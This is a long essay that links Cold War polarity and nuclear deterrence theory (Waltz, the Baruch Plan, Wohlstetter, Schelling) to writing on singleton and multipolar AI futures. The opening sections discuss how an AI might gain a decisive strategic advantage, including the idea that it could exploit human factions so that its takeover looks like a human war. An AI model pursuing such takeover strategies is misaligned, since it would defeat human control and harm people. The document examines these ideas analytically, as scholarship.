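# From Cold War polarity theory to singleton and multipolar AI futures

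## Polarity, anarchy and the singleton: the terms of the question

Polarity theory, in international relations, is about how the number of great powers affects war and order. It took shape during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were more powerful than any other state, and scholars returned to it in the 1990s, when the United States was the only superpower left. Writers on advanced AI have since asked a similar question about whether a single agent will control the future, or several will share it, if machines surpass people in general intelligence.

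Scholars of international relations and writers on AI both ask whether it matters if power lies with one, two or many actors. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, ask how, and how much, the distribution of capabilities shapes international politics. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) divides AI futures into "monotheism", in which one artificial general intelligence controls everything, and "polytheism", in which many AIs hold roughly equivalent power for a long time. According to the essay, most discussion of AI assumed the monotheistic case until recently. The two literatures share some vocabulary, but a word such as "multipolar" does not mean the same thing in both.

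### Poles and polarity

A pole is a state powerful enough to count as a great power in its system. Ikenberry and colleagues take the standard test from *Theory of International Politics* (1979) by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. A pole commands an especially large share of the resources that states use to achieve their ends, and it excels in every component of power: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces and the competence of its institutions. Polarity is the number of poles in a system. Scholars largely agree that there were four or more before 1945 (multipolarity), two by about 1950 (bipolarity) and one by the 1990s (unipolarity).

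Whether a state is a pole depends on how its capabilities compare with those of other states, not on whether it reaches a fixed level of strength. In 2006 the United States produced about 27% of world output at current prices and accounted for 46% of world military spending. China's shares were 5.5% and 4%. Poles are rarely that easy to count. Even during the Cold War, analysts debated whether the Soviet Union had the full set of capabilities that a pole needs.

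Some scholars think this standard is too strict. Critics of Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, who argue that the world is still unipolar, objected in *Foreign Affairs* that great powers have never been equals in any quantitative sense. On their broader definition, a pole needs enough resources, reach and skill to influence the calculations of other leading states in peacetime and to make a good showing against them in war. Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union all counted as poles by that definition. Scholars can therefore agree on the figures for American and Chinese power but disagree about the number of poles because they define a pole differently.

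### Anarchy, hierarchy and neorealism

Anarchy, in this literature, is the absence of any authority above states. An anarchic system can still be orderly, with long periods of peace, treaties and diplomatic routine, but no one can enforce the promises states make. Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that, with nobody above them to keep the peace, states must allow for the possibility that a friend will later turn against them. The history of wartime alliances is consistent with this. Two grand coalitions fought Napoleon and one fought in each world war, and all four broke up after they had won.

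Hierarchy is the opposite of anarchy. In a hierarchy, some actors hold authority over others, as Rome did over its provinces. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), excludes such empires from polarity theory because an imperial centre divides and rules its subjects, whereas a great power faces independent states that can combine against it.

Neorealism is Waltz's theory that anarchy and the distribution of power explain the main patterns of international politics. Waltz also accepted the name "structural realism", and used the two terms interchangeably in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*. In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer, another prominent realist, reduces the theory to two assumptions: states are the key actors in a system with no higher authority, and their primary motive is to survive. Neorealists therefore look outside the state for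 explanations. When British and French expeditions confronted each other at Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898, the two countries did not go to war. Waltz, following Christopher Layne, attributed this to Germany, which neither country could safely ignore while fighting the other, rather than to their democratic institutions. Waltz also used the theory to argue that a world with two great powers is safer than one with many.

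Neorealists expect balancing more than any other behaviour. When one state is much stronger, others build up their own strength or form alliances to offset it. Waltz's examples include the Habsburg ruler Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler, whose drives for dominance all met such resistance. Yet Waltz did not think balancing was inevitable. In Europe after the Cold War, American leadership suppressed it, partly because European governments preferred a distant leader to a nearby one.

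Much of this reasoning treats a state as a unitary rational actor, meaning a single agent with consistent goals that chooses the best means to achieve them. The assumption matters most where scholars apply game theory to deterrence and arms control, since a game requires players with preferences. Historians of 1914 often write about what "Germany" wanted, although Waltz described a German government that answered to domestic interests and so followed policies bound to frighten both Britain and Russia. The European Union fits the assumption poorly for a different reason. In 2000 Waltz judged that it had the population, wealth, technology and military means of a great power, but lacked the unity to be a pole because it could act abroad only with its members' consent.

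Not all neorealists accept the assumption that states are rational, either. According to Mearsheimer, Waltz assumed that states often behave foolishly, which Mearsheimer thinks would make the world more competitive than Waltz described.

### The singleton and decisive strategic advantage

The central term in the AI literature is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

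Very different things could meet this definition. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten. A singleton might leave its inhabitants free to pursue their own goals, as a liberal state does, and a machine might do little more than guarantee security, almost unnoticed. World government is only one of many types, and a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that no participant wants but none can safely leave.

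One route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom devotes a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to the idea. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the size of the necessary lead depends on the period, since technology sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy. A state that can devastate its rival but would be devastated in return has no decisive strategic advantage, and neither does an AI that destroys both civilisation and itself.

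Historical examples of a decisive advantage are hard to agree on. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Others replied that epidemics and local rebels had helped the Spaniards. Some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also exploit human factions, so its takeover might look from outside like a war between people. If that is right, a decisive advantage could include skill at using other people's forces as well as superior force of one's own.

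A decisive strategic advantage might not lead to a singleton, because its holder might decline to use it. A singleton might also form without such an advantage, if governments came to agree that only a common authority could solve their shared problems.

AI writers call the alternative to a singleton a multipolar scenario. Arnold and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, define it as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Multipolarity in international relations requires at least three great powers, but in AI writing two powers are enough, and they may be companies or machines as well as states. *Paths to singleton*, an outline of possible outcomes of an AI takeoff, describes humanity's current situation as a potentially unstable multipolar arrangement because many agents each control some resources. By that standard, the world of 1995 was also multipolar, though political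 scientists would call it unipolar because it had only one superpower.

### Three kinds of "one"

A unipole, a hegemon and a singleton each have no equal, but in different respects. Ikenberry and colleagues use "unipolarity" to describe only the distribution of material capabilities, not how much influence the strongest state has or whether others regard its position as legitimate. Robert Jervis likewise holds in *Unipolarity* (2012) that calling the world unipolar neither praises American leadership nor accuses the United States of having established a worldwide empire.

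Hegemony, by contrast, is a political relationship in which a hegemon leads and others follow its rules. The United States was the hegemon in the Bretton Woods monetary system after the Second World War, and the system strongly affected what other governments could do. In 1971, when the system no longer served American interests, the Nixon administration broke with it.

A state can be a hegemon without being a unipole. According to *Influence and Hegemony* (2017), both liberals and realists date American hegemony from 1945. Yet Monteiro does not count 1945–49 as unipolar, because the Soviet Union had unquestioned superiority in conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass. Monteiro also defines "hegemon" more strictly than most of these writers do, as a state that controls the external behaviour of all others. The table uses the weaker sense.

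| | Unipole | Hegemon | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of its position | Far more material power than any other state | Rules that other states follow | The final decision at the highest level |
| Other actors | Sovereign states, some able to deter it | Sovereign states that accept its lead | None able to threaten its supremacy |
| Anarchy | Continues | Continues | Ends |
| Example | The United States after the Soviet collapse | The United States among its allies after 1945 | None yet; a world republic or a dominant superintelligent machine would qualify |

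Anarchy survives under a unipole because the unipole's superiority is incomplete. It cannot control events everywhere, and other states keep a good deal of freedom on matters they care about more than the unipole does. Monteiro classes eight nuclear-armed states, from China and Russia to North Korea, as "major powers", which can deter any state from attacking them but cannot project force as the United States can.

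A singleton would remove that condition. Waltz distinguished changes *in* the international system from changes *of* it. Nuclear weapons were a change in the system, and so was the fall in the number of great powers to two and then to one, because states still had to look after their own security. A change of the system would turn international politics into something else, and the past would no longer be a guide to the future. A singleton would be such a change. Polarity theory may therefore help explain the approach to a singleton, for instance how rivals react when one state pulls ahead, but it offers little evidence about life under one. Monteiro similarly would not apply a theory of unipolarity to a world in which one state controlled the external behaviour of the rest.

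One of Bostrom's cases does not fit neatly into the contrast between anarchy and a singleton. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could form if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, since the values and the people who hold them would together make up an "agency" in a broad sense. Waltz would probably have denied that this ended anarchy. Against those who expected democracy to bring lasting peace, he argued that a world made up entirely of democracies would still be anarchic because no authority would stand above them. The same applies to a world of like-minded sovereign states. The claim that a singleton ends anarchy is straightforward for a world government or a dominant machine, but for agreement on values alone it depends on Bostrom's broad sense of "agency".

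### Evidence of influence

Someone writing about AI who reasons like a Cold War strategist may or may not have drawn on Cold War theory. A text can cite the earlier theory, draw an explicit analogy to the Cold War, borrow a term, or only resemble the earlier reasoning.

Citation is the firmest evidence of where an idea came from. Within polarity theory, for example, Wohlforth's 1999 article "The Stability of a Unipolar World" cites Waltz's 1964 essay "The Stability of a Bipolar World" and adopts its definition of stability.

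A writer who draws an explicit analogy to the Cold War has its history in mind, but not necessarily any theory of it. In the reading group that Grace ran, two participants used the early nuclear age to think about AI. One called the Manhattan Project "our canonical example" of a possible decisive strategic advantage and suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities at once. The other doubted this because the Soviet Union had recovered from enormous losses of territory, troops and industry in 1941–42.

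Bostrom's use of the word "multipolar" is even weaker evidence that he drew on polarity theory. His 2005 note warns of the dangers of creating a singleton by force in "a multipolar world", but its five references concern nanotechnology, space colonisation, human evolution and the growth of social organisation, and none is to a polarity theorist. The language of poles had also long been used outside academia. In 2000, Waltz quoted the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, on the wish for a world "of several poles", so Bostrom could have picked up the word from the news.

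Bostrom holds that some coordination problems, including arms races, may be unsolvable while many independent agencies exist at the top level. That is close to the neorealist view of anarchy, but the resemblance alone is not evidence of borrowing, because anyone who thinks about armed rivals with no authority above them could reach that view independently. A resemblance can still matter for judging an argument. If an AI writer assumes that each rival acts as one rational agent, the objections to that assumption apply whether or not the writer has read Waltz.

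## 1945–1966: From the American nuclear monopoly to mutual deterrence

For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Writers on AI, including Bostrom, later treated this period as a case in which one state might have made itself supreme but did not. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. By the mid-1960s each superpower could do terrible damage to the other even after being attacked, and American strategists had developed a theory of when such a balance would hold.

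### What the monopoly was worth

The American arsenal was small. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, a fact sheet from the 1990s, lists two weapons in 1945, 13 in 1947 and 170 in 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures for every year.

| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Weapons (Gartner) | Total yield in megatons (Department of Energy) |
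|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

The difference may come from what counts as a bomb. In the spring of 1947, the United States probably had enough parts for seven, none of them fully assembled. A year later, tests in the Marshall Islands proved designs that got more explosive power from the same material, and the stockpile then grew quickly.

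Very few people knew these numbers, and most of those who argued in public about how to use the monopoly were not among them. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the law that put the bombs under civilian control, complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

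Delivering the bombs would also have been slow. The bombers of the late 1940s needed overseas bases to reach the Soviet Union, and the bombs belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces had little training in handling them and few suitable facilities, according to *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein's (2025) history of President Truman's nuclear policy. In September 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, officers briefed Truman on plans for storage sites in Britain that would save ten days in an emergency.

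American planners doubted that such a force could win a war. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect the offensive alone to make the Soviet Union surrender, and it judged that the Soviet army would still be free to advance into western Europe.

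The bomb brought few diplomatic gains either. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, at first took a hard line with the Soviet Union. He accepted the idea of international control in late 1945, after he realised that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

### An international authority for atomic energy

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how international control of atomic energy might work. The committee turned to a board of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and was chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is their study, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

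The consultants first considered a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it. Most of the work needed to make a bomb is also needed to produce atomic power, so a government could make much of the progress towards a weapon without breaking any rule. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion might need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question people of every rank in a foreign country, and they could not search intelligently for a kind of factory they had never heard of. A government that feared its neighbour was cheating would have a strong reason to cheat as well.

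They proposed instead to take all the dangerous work away from individual nations. An Atomic Development Authority would own or control the world's uranium, run the plants that produced material for bombs, and do its own research to stay ahead of any country that cheated. Countries could still do safe work under licence, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine. Inspection would be much easier, because any national plant doing dangerous work would itself be a violation.

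The consultants also planned for the Authority's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles across many countries to maintain a "strategic balance". A military guard at each plant could be little more than a token, so the real protection was that if one government seized the plants on its territory, others could seize those on their own. The Authority would have been far weaker than a singleton in Bostrom's sense because, despite its monopoly of atomic work, its safety in a crisis would have depended on a balance among states.

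Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations, and Baruch kept the Authority but added punishment. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for swift and certain penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. He justified this by warning that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

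This came closer to a world government, at least in one field, because no great power could legally have blocked a decision against itself. But the Authority would have had no army, and punishing the Soviet Union would have meant war with it. For that reason, Zaidi and Dafoe consider the veto, which took up much of the debate, strategically worthless.

The order of the steps mattered more. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once an adequate system of control was working, but the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a survey of raw materials near the beginning. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could have abandoned the process halfway and lost little. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy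 their stocks within three months, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would have given up its bombs before it had any assurance that the Soviet Union was not building them.

The Soviet position softened a little that autumn. In November, Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files. But control would come under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On 31 December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

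Stalin would probably not have accepted any plan. He had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his proposal. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. That is a late recollection, but the bomb programme supports it. The Americans were hardly more willing to take a risk. They had sent most of their wartime army home and, according to a history of the Manhattan Project by OSTI, the Energy Department's office of scientific information, they believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Both governments also knew the monopoly was temporary, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait and gave Americans who feared a Soviet bomb a reason to consider acting before the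 Soviets had one.

### Preventive war: Russell and von Neumann

Preventive war means attacking a rival now because it will be more dangerous later. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of a chapter by Bostrom, gives the usual account, in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported a preventive nuclear war and the mathematician John von Neumann was another prominent advocate. It quotes neither man. The surviving evidence about Russell is much better than that about von Neumann.

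Russell wanted a world government and was willing to threaten war to get one. In October 1945 he wrote that war would be justifiable if the Soviet Union, after time for reflection, refused to join a confederation to control atomic weapons. He went further in May 1948, in a private letter to an American, Walter Marseille, writing that a war would be worth the terrible harm it caused if it destroyed communism and established world government. That November, newspapers reported that he had called for an attack on the Soviet Union in a talk at Westminster School. Russell disputed the reports.

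Russell's later statements conflict. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported preventive war a communist invention. In a 1959 BBC interview, he confirmed that he had favoured threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control, and said he would have been prepared to carry out the threat. The usual account is therefore roughly right, but it omits that Russell mostly proposed an ultimatum, which the Soviet Union could have met by accepting something like the Baruch Plan.

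Von Neumann, a founder of game theory who had helped design the Nagasaki bomb, is known as an advocate of preventive war largely because of one remark. He is supposed to have said that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. The remark comes from an article by Clay Blair in *Life* magazine in February 1957, just after von Neumann's death, so he could not confirm or deny it. Writers usually date it to 1950, when the American nuclear monopoly was already over. In a 1951 letter to Lewis Strauss, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, von Neumann wrote that the conflict with the Soviet Union would very probably lead to total war and that the United States should arm as fast as it could, but he did not propose starting the war.

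Truman had practical reasons to reject preventive war, including the small American arsenal and the Soviet army in Europe. He also had a strong personal aversion to the bomb. In July 1948 the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, asked him to hand the whole stockpile to the armed forces. Truman replied that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people, and two days later he refused the request. The refusal is a matter of record, but much of Wellerstein's account of these meetings comes from Lilienthal's diary. Lilienthal by then headed the Atomic Energy Commission and opposed Forrestal in the dispute, so the diary may overstate Truman's doubts.

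Wellerstein thinks Truman's efforts to keep the bomb under his own authority helped prevent its use. Ross, in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, finds the book compelling overall but thinks it covers 1945 to 1950 in less depth than the bombings of 1945 or the Korean War. Truman did not rule out using the bomb in a war that someone else started. In September 1948 he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to decide to use it, but would do so if necessary. NSC-30, a secret policy paper from the same month, left the choice to the president and warned against giving Soviet leaders any reason to think the United States might not use the bomb.

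By then American officials wanted the bomb to discourage an attack. In April 1950 NSC-68, a review of American strategy after the Soviet test, rejected preventive war. It argued that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet government give in and that many Americans would find it repugnant.

### Why matching arsenals is not enough

The political scientist Bernard Brodie set out the basic idea of nuclear deterrence in *The Absolute Weapon* in 1946. No air defence could stop every bomber, and one bomb could destroy a city, so once two hostile countries had the weapon, each would have to expect to lose its own cities if it attacked. Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, now had to be to avert them. He also thought that superior numbers would lose much of their value. If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy a country's economy, having 6,000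 would give its enemy little further advantage.

All this depended on the victim's ability to retaliate. Brodie saw that and urged the United States to guarantee that ability, but he wrote before anyone had studied in detail what a surprise attack would do to the retaliating force. Albert Wohlstetter led such a study in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. American strategy relied on bombers that would operate from a few unprotected overseas bases, and Wohlstetter's team found that a Soviet attack on those bases could leave almost nothing to retaliate with. In a commentary in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), the economist Alain Enthoven, who later ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, credits the study with the idea of a "second-strike capability".

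Wohlstetter (1958) brought the argument to a wider public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He disputed the common belief that deterrence was automatic once both sides had hydrogen bombs. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a Soviet attack would be madness even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads and missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. If the bombers stood in strong shelters at ten separate bases, each had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack of that size.

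Deterrence depends on the force that would be left after an attack, so matching the enemy's weapons one for one does not solve this problem. Two warheads might destroy a hundred bombers parked on two airfields, though a comparison of arsenals would count them the same as a hundred dispersed bombers. The force must also overcome the five other obstacles on Wohlstetter's list. The country must be able to afford the force and operate it safely in peacetime. After an attack, leaders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The surviving bombers or missiles must have the range to reach their targets, get past the enemy's defences, and destroy targets that may be in shelters.

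A weapon that does well on one of these counts may do badly on another. Polaris submarines, which carried nuclear missiles, were hard to find but also hard to send orders to. Small missiles were easier to hide and disperse, but could carry fewer decoys. Keeping bombers in the air protected them, but it was very expensive and increased the risk of accidents. Wohlstetter found that American bombers were in the air about 4 per cent of the time, although many people believed that a third of them were always airborne and ready for combat.

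Some analysts hoped that uncertainty alone would deter an attack, because no attacker could be sure of destroying everything. Wohlstetter and his colleagues thought this argument too simple. In a 1956 RAND report, which Enthoven quotes, they asked how big a gamble the attack would be and what alternatives the attacker had. A government that expected disaster if it did nothing might accept a very large gamble.

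Wohlstetter's general argument has held up better than his estimate of the danger. In 1958 the Soviet Union had 869 nuclear weapons and the United States had 9,822, according to CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. A small force can destroy a larger one that is badly protected, but a surprise attack on the scale Wohlstetter feared would have required many long-range missiles. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for them. In the early 1960s Soviet leaders had more reason than American leaders to worry about whether their forces would survive an attack.

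### Would 20 launchers out of 400 deter?

Suppose a country has 400 launchers, each with one half-megaton warhead, and an attack would destroy 95 per cent of them, leaving 20. Whether those 20 deter the attack depends on how many of their warheads would reach their targets and how much damage the attacker is willing to suffer.

Wohlstetter estimates that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. If half of the twenty surviving launchers got a warhead through, the attacker would lose about 900,000 people in two such cities. With good blast shelters, it would take about 60 weapons to kill half the people in one city.

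A formula gives the share of launchers that an attacker must destroy before deterrence fails. Let *N* be the number of launchers, *d* the share that the attacker destroys, and *p* the chance that a surviving launcher gets its warhead to the target. The expected number of arriving warheads is *N* × (1 − *d*) × *p*. If deterring the attacker takes *W* arriving warheads, deterrence fails once *d* exceeds 1 − *W* / (*N* × *p*). The table uses 400 launchers, a *p* of one half, and cities without shelters.

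| Damage needed to deter the attacker | Warheads that must arrive | Launchers that must survive | Deterrence fails if the attacker destroys more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead on any city | 1 | 2 | 99.5% |
| Half the people in one city of 900,000 | 5 | 10 | 97.5% |
| The same in two cities | 10 | 20 | 95% |
| The same in ten cities | 50 | 100 | 75% |
| Ten million deaths | about 111 | about 222 | about 44% |

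Twenty survivors are therefore more than enough against a government that would not risk one city, and just enough against one that would accept the loss of one city but not two. They fall far short against a government that would accept millions of deaths. Strategists of the period disagreed about which kind they faced. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) asked whether a guarantee of "only small damage", such as ten million Russian dead, would be enough to deter a general war. Most governments would surely regard such a loss as a catastrophe, but the Soviet Union had survived more than twice as many deaths in the Second World War.

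A technical lead can end deterrence in two ways, which reinforce each other. Better sensors and more accurate missiles raise *d*, the share of launchers that the attacker destroys. Better missile defences lower *p*, the chance that a surviving launcher gets its warhead through. Because the two effects combine, neither the attack nor the defence has to be perfect. Suppose a new defence stops nine out of ten warheads that would otherwise have arrived, so that *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.05. An attacker unwilling to lose half of one city then needs to destroy only 75 per cent of the launchers instead of 97.5 per cent.

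The average number of surviving launchers can mislead, because it doesn't show how likely it is that none survives. If each of 400 launchers independently has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, an average of four survive, and the chance that none survives is only about 2 per cent. But the launchers may share a weakness. Suppose the attacker has a way to track every submarine that carries them, with a 95 per cent chance of working and a 5 per cent chance of failing completely. Although an average of twenty launchers survive, the attacker will face either none or all 400. A cautious government would refuse that gamble, but one that already expected to be attacked might take it.

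### How fear of a first strike can cause one

The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked with Wohlstetter and others at RAND, explained how two governments that both want peace could still go to war. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he compared them to a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. Both would like the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

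Vulnerable forces make this worse. Suppose two countries' forces are so exposed that whichever strikes first will lose 2 million people to the other's surviving weapons, while the victim will lose 40 million. A leader who only wants to minimise expected deaths at home should strike first if the chance that the other side is about to attack is greater than 2 in 40, or 5 per cent. If both forces are instead so well protected that the side that strikes first will lose 38 million people, the threshold rises to 95 per cent. The leaders in the two cases may be equally peaceful, but in the first a false alarm or a rumour might be enough to start a war.

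Each side's fear also increases the other's. If the other government can make the same calculation, it knows that a 5 per cent suspicion is enough to make its rival attack, and this gives it a reason to strike first. Crisis stability means that this pressure is absent because neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems close. This reasoning treats each government as one calm decision-maker and leaves out accidents and bureaucracies. For Schelling, the balance was stable only when neither side could use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back, and equal numbers of weapons alone did not ensure this.

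Schelling concluded from this that a missile that can destroy a city but cannot hit an enemy's missiles is in a sense a defensive weapon, because it is useless for a disarming first strike. He also argued that defences for cities may be dangerous, because they could protect an attacker from retaliation already weakened by its first strike. Disarmament, in his view, can make things worse if it leaves each side with so few weapons that a few hidden ones would be enough for a successful surprise attack.

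In the 1950s, the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet army invaded western Europe, but its bombers were vulnerable to a surprise attack. In a crisis, Soviet leaders who believed the threat might have decided that attacking the bombers was their least bad option, as Enthoven points out in his commentary in Zarate and Sokolski. President Kennedy sped up the deployment of Minuteman missiles in underground silos and Polaris missiles in submarines, and officially renamed the "strategic offensive forces" the "strategic retaliatory forces".

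These measures did not stop the arms race. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin treated the pressure to strike in a crisis and the pressure to build more weapons as separate problems. Arms-race stability exists when neither side can gain much by building up faster than the other, which depends partly on cost. Wohlstetter calculated that one missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy a squadron of heavy bombers costing about half a billion dollars over five years. Even allowing for inaccurate and unreliable missiles, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one. A country that tried to protect its bombers just by buying more of them would lose that race. Silos and submarines reduced the attacker's advantage.

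The need for weapons that would survive a first strike could also justify almost any increase in the arsenal. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, used Wohlstetter's argument to demand a deterrent that was "overwhelming — not marginal". By 1965 the United States had about 32,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 6,000, according to CNDP. Both countries were still building more, although they had much less to gain from a first strike than before.

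### Bargaining with the power to hurt

Schelling also argued that once neither side could win a nuclear war, a government could still use its nuclear weapons to bargain. The Soviet Union and the United States wanted different things in Berlin, for example, but both wanted to avoid a war, so each could try to make the other give way. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he distinguished taking something by force from threatening pain to make someone hand it over. With nuclear weapons, a country could threaten an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and the threat worked best if it never had to be carried out.

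But such threats are hard to believe. If the Soviet Union had seized West Berlin, an American president might not have started a war that would destroy American cities. One of Schelling's answers was commitment, in which a government deliberately makes it hard for itself to back down. The small American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but its soldiers would have died in an attack, and a president would then have found it very difficult to do nothing.

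Another answer was what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose can still take steps that make one more likely, such as sending ships to confront an opponent's. Schelling compared this to two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but if one moves towards the edge, where the ground is loose, both could fall, and the more frightened one may give in. In a crisis between nuclear powers, the side willing to run the greater risk may therefore prevail even if it has fewer weapons. The danger is that both sides think they are the more determined and keep raising the risk.

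Schelling also distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence. In deterrence, a state threatens an opponent to keep it from acting, and can then wait. In compellence, the state threatens the opponent to make it act, usually by a deadline and in full view of others, so giving in is more humiliating. This helps explain why the American monopoly was of so little use for imposing a world authority. Russell's ultimatum would have required Stalin to admit foreign inspectors and abandon his bomb programme before it produced a weapon. To enforce the demand, the United States would have had to start a war with a few dozen bombs against a country with the strongest army in Europe.

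## 1957–1990: Whether two great powers are safer than many

Wohlstetter and Schelling took a world of two nuclear superpowers as given and asked how it could avoid war. Other scholars asked whether two was a good number of great powers. Most earlier writers on diplomacy would have said no. Europe before 1914 had five or more great powers, and the classical view was that the others would form a coalition against any state that grew too strong. Deutsch and Singer's *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964) gave this view a mathematical form. But in the same year, Waltz argued that two great powers were safer than many.

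### Kaplan's rules for a balance of power

The political scientist Morton Kaplan had already tried to state what great powers must do if a balance among many of them is to last. Haas (1970), in *International Subsystems*, describes Kaplan's work as a codification of classical balance-of-power theory. In 1957 Kaplan gave six rules, which amount to the following:

1. Increase your capabilities, but negotiate rather than fight.
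2. Fight rather than miss a chance to increase your capabilities.
3. Stop fighting rather than eliminate another great power.
4. Oppose any state or coalition that threatens to dominate the rest.
5. Restrain any state that wants to put an authority above states.
6. Let a defeated great power back into the system, or promote a lesser state to replace it, and treat every great power as an acceptable partner.

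The first two rules allow a good deal of war, and the rest keep war from destroying the system. The countries that defeated Napoleon roughly followed the third and sixth rules when they left France a great power and admitted it to their councils in 1818. The victors of the First World War at first kept both Germany and Soviet Russia out of the League of Nations.

Kaplan thought such a system needed at least five great powers. With only three, two can combine against the third, and if they destroy it, a single breach of the rules has made the system bipolar. With five, a threatened state has more possible partners, and losing one power does less damage.

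Nothing forces a state to preserve a rival for the sake of the system, and a government about to win a war may have more to gain from destroying its rival. Waltz's theory does not depend on such restraint, because he expected balances to form among states that want only to survive, whether or not any of them wants a balance.

### Interaction opportunities and divided attention

Deutsch and Singer thought that a larger number of powers would by itself make war less likely, without relying on statesmen to follow rules. They defined a system's stability as the probability that it will keep its essential characteristics, with no nation becoming dominant, most members surviving and no large-scale war breaking out. A single country's stability is the probability that it will stay independent without much risk of having to fight for survival. A system can therefore be more stable for its great powers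 than for the small states they divide among themselves.

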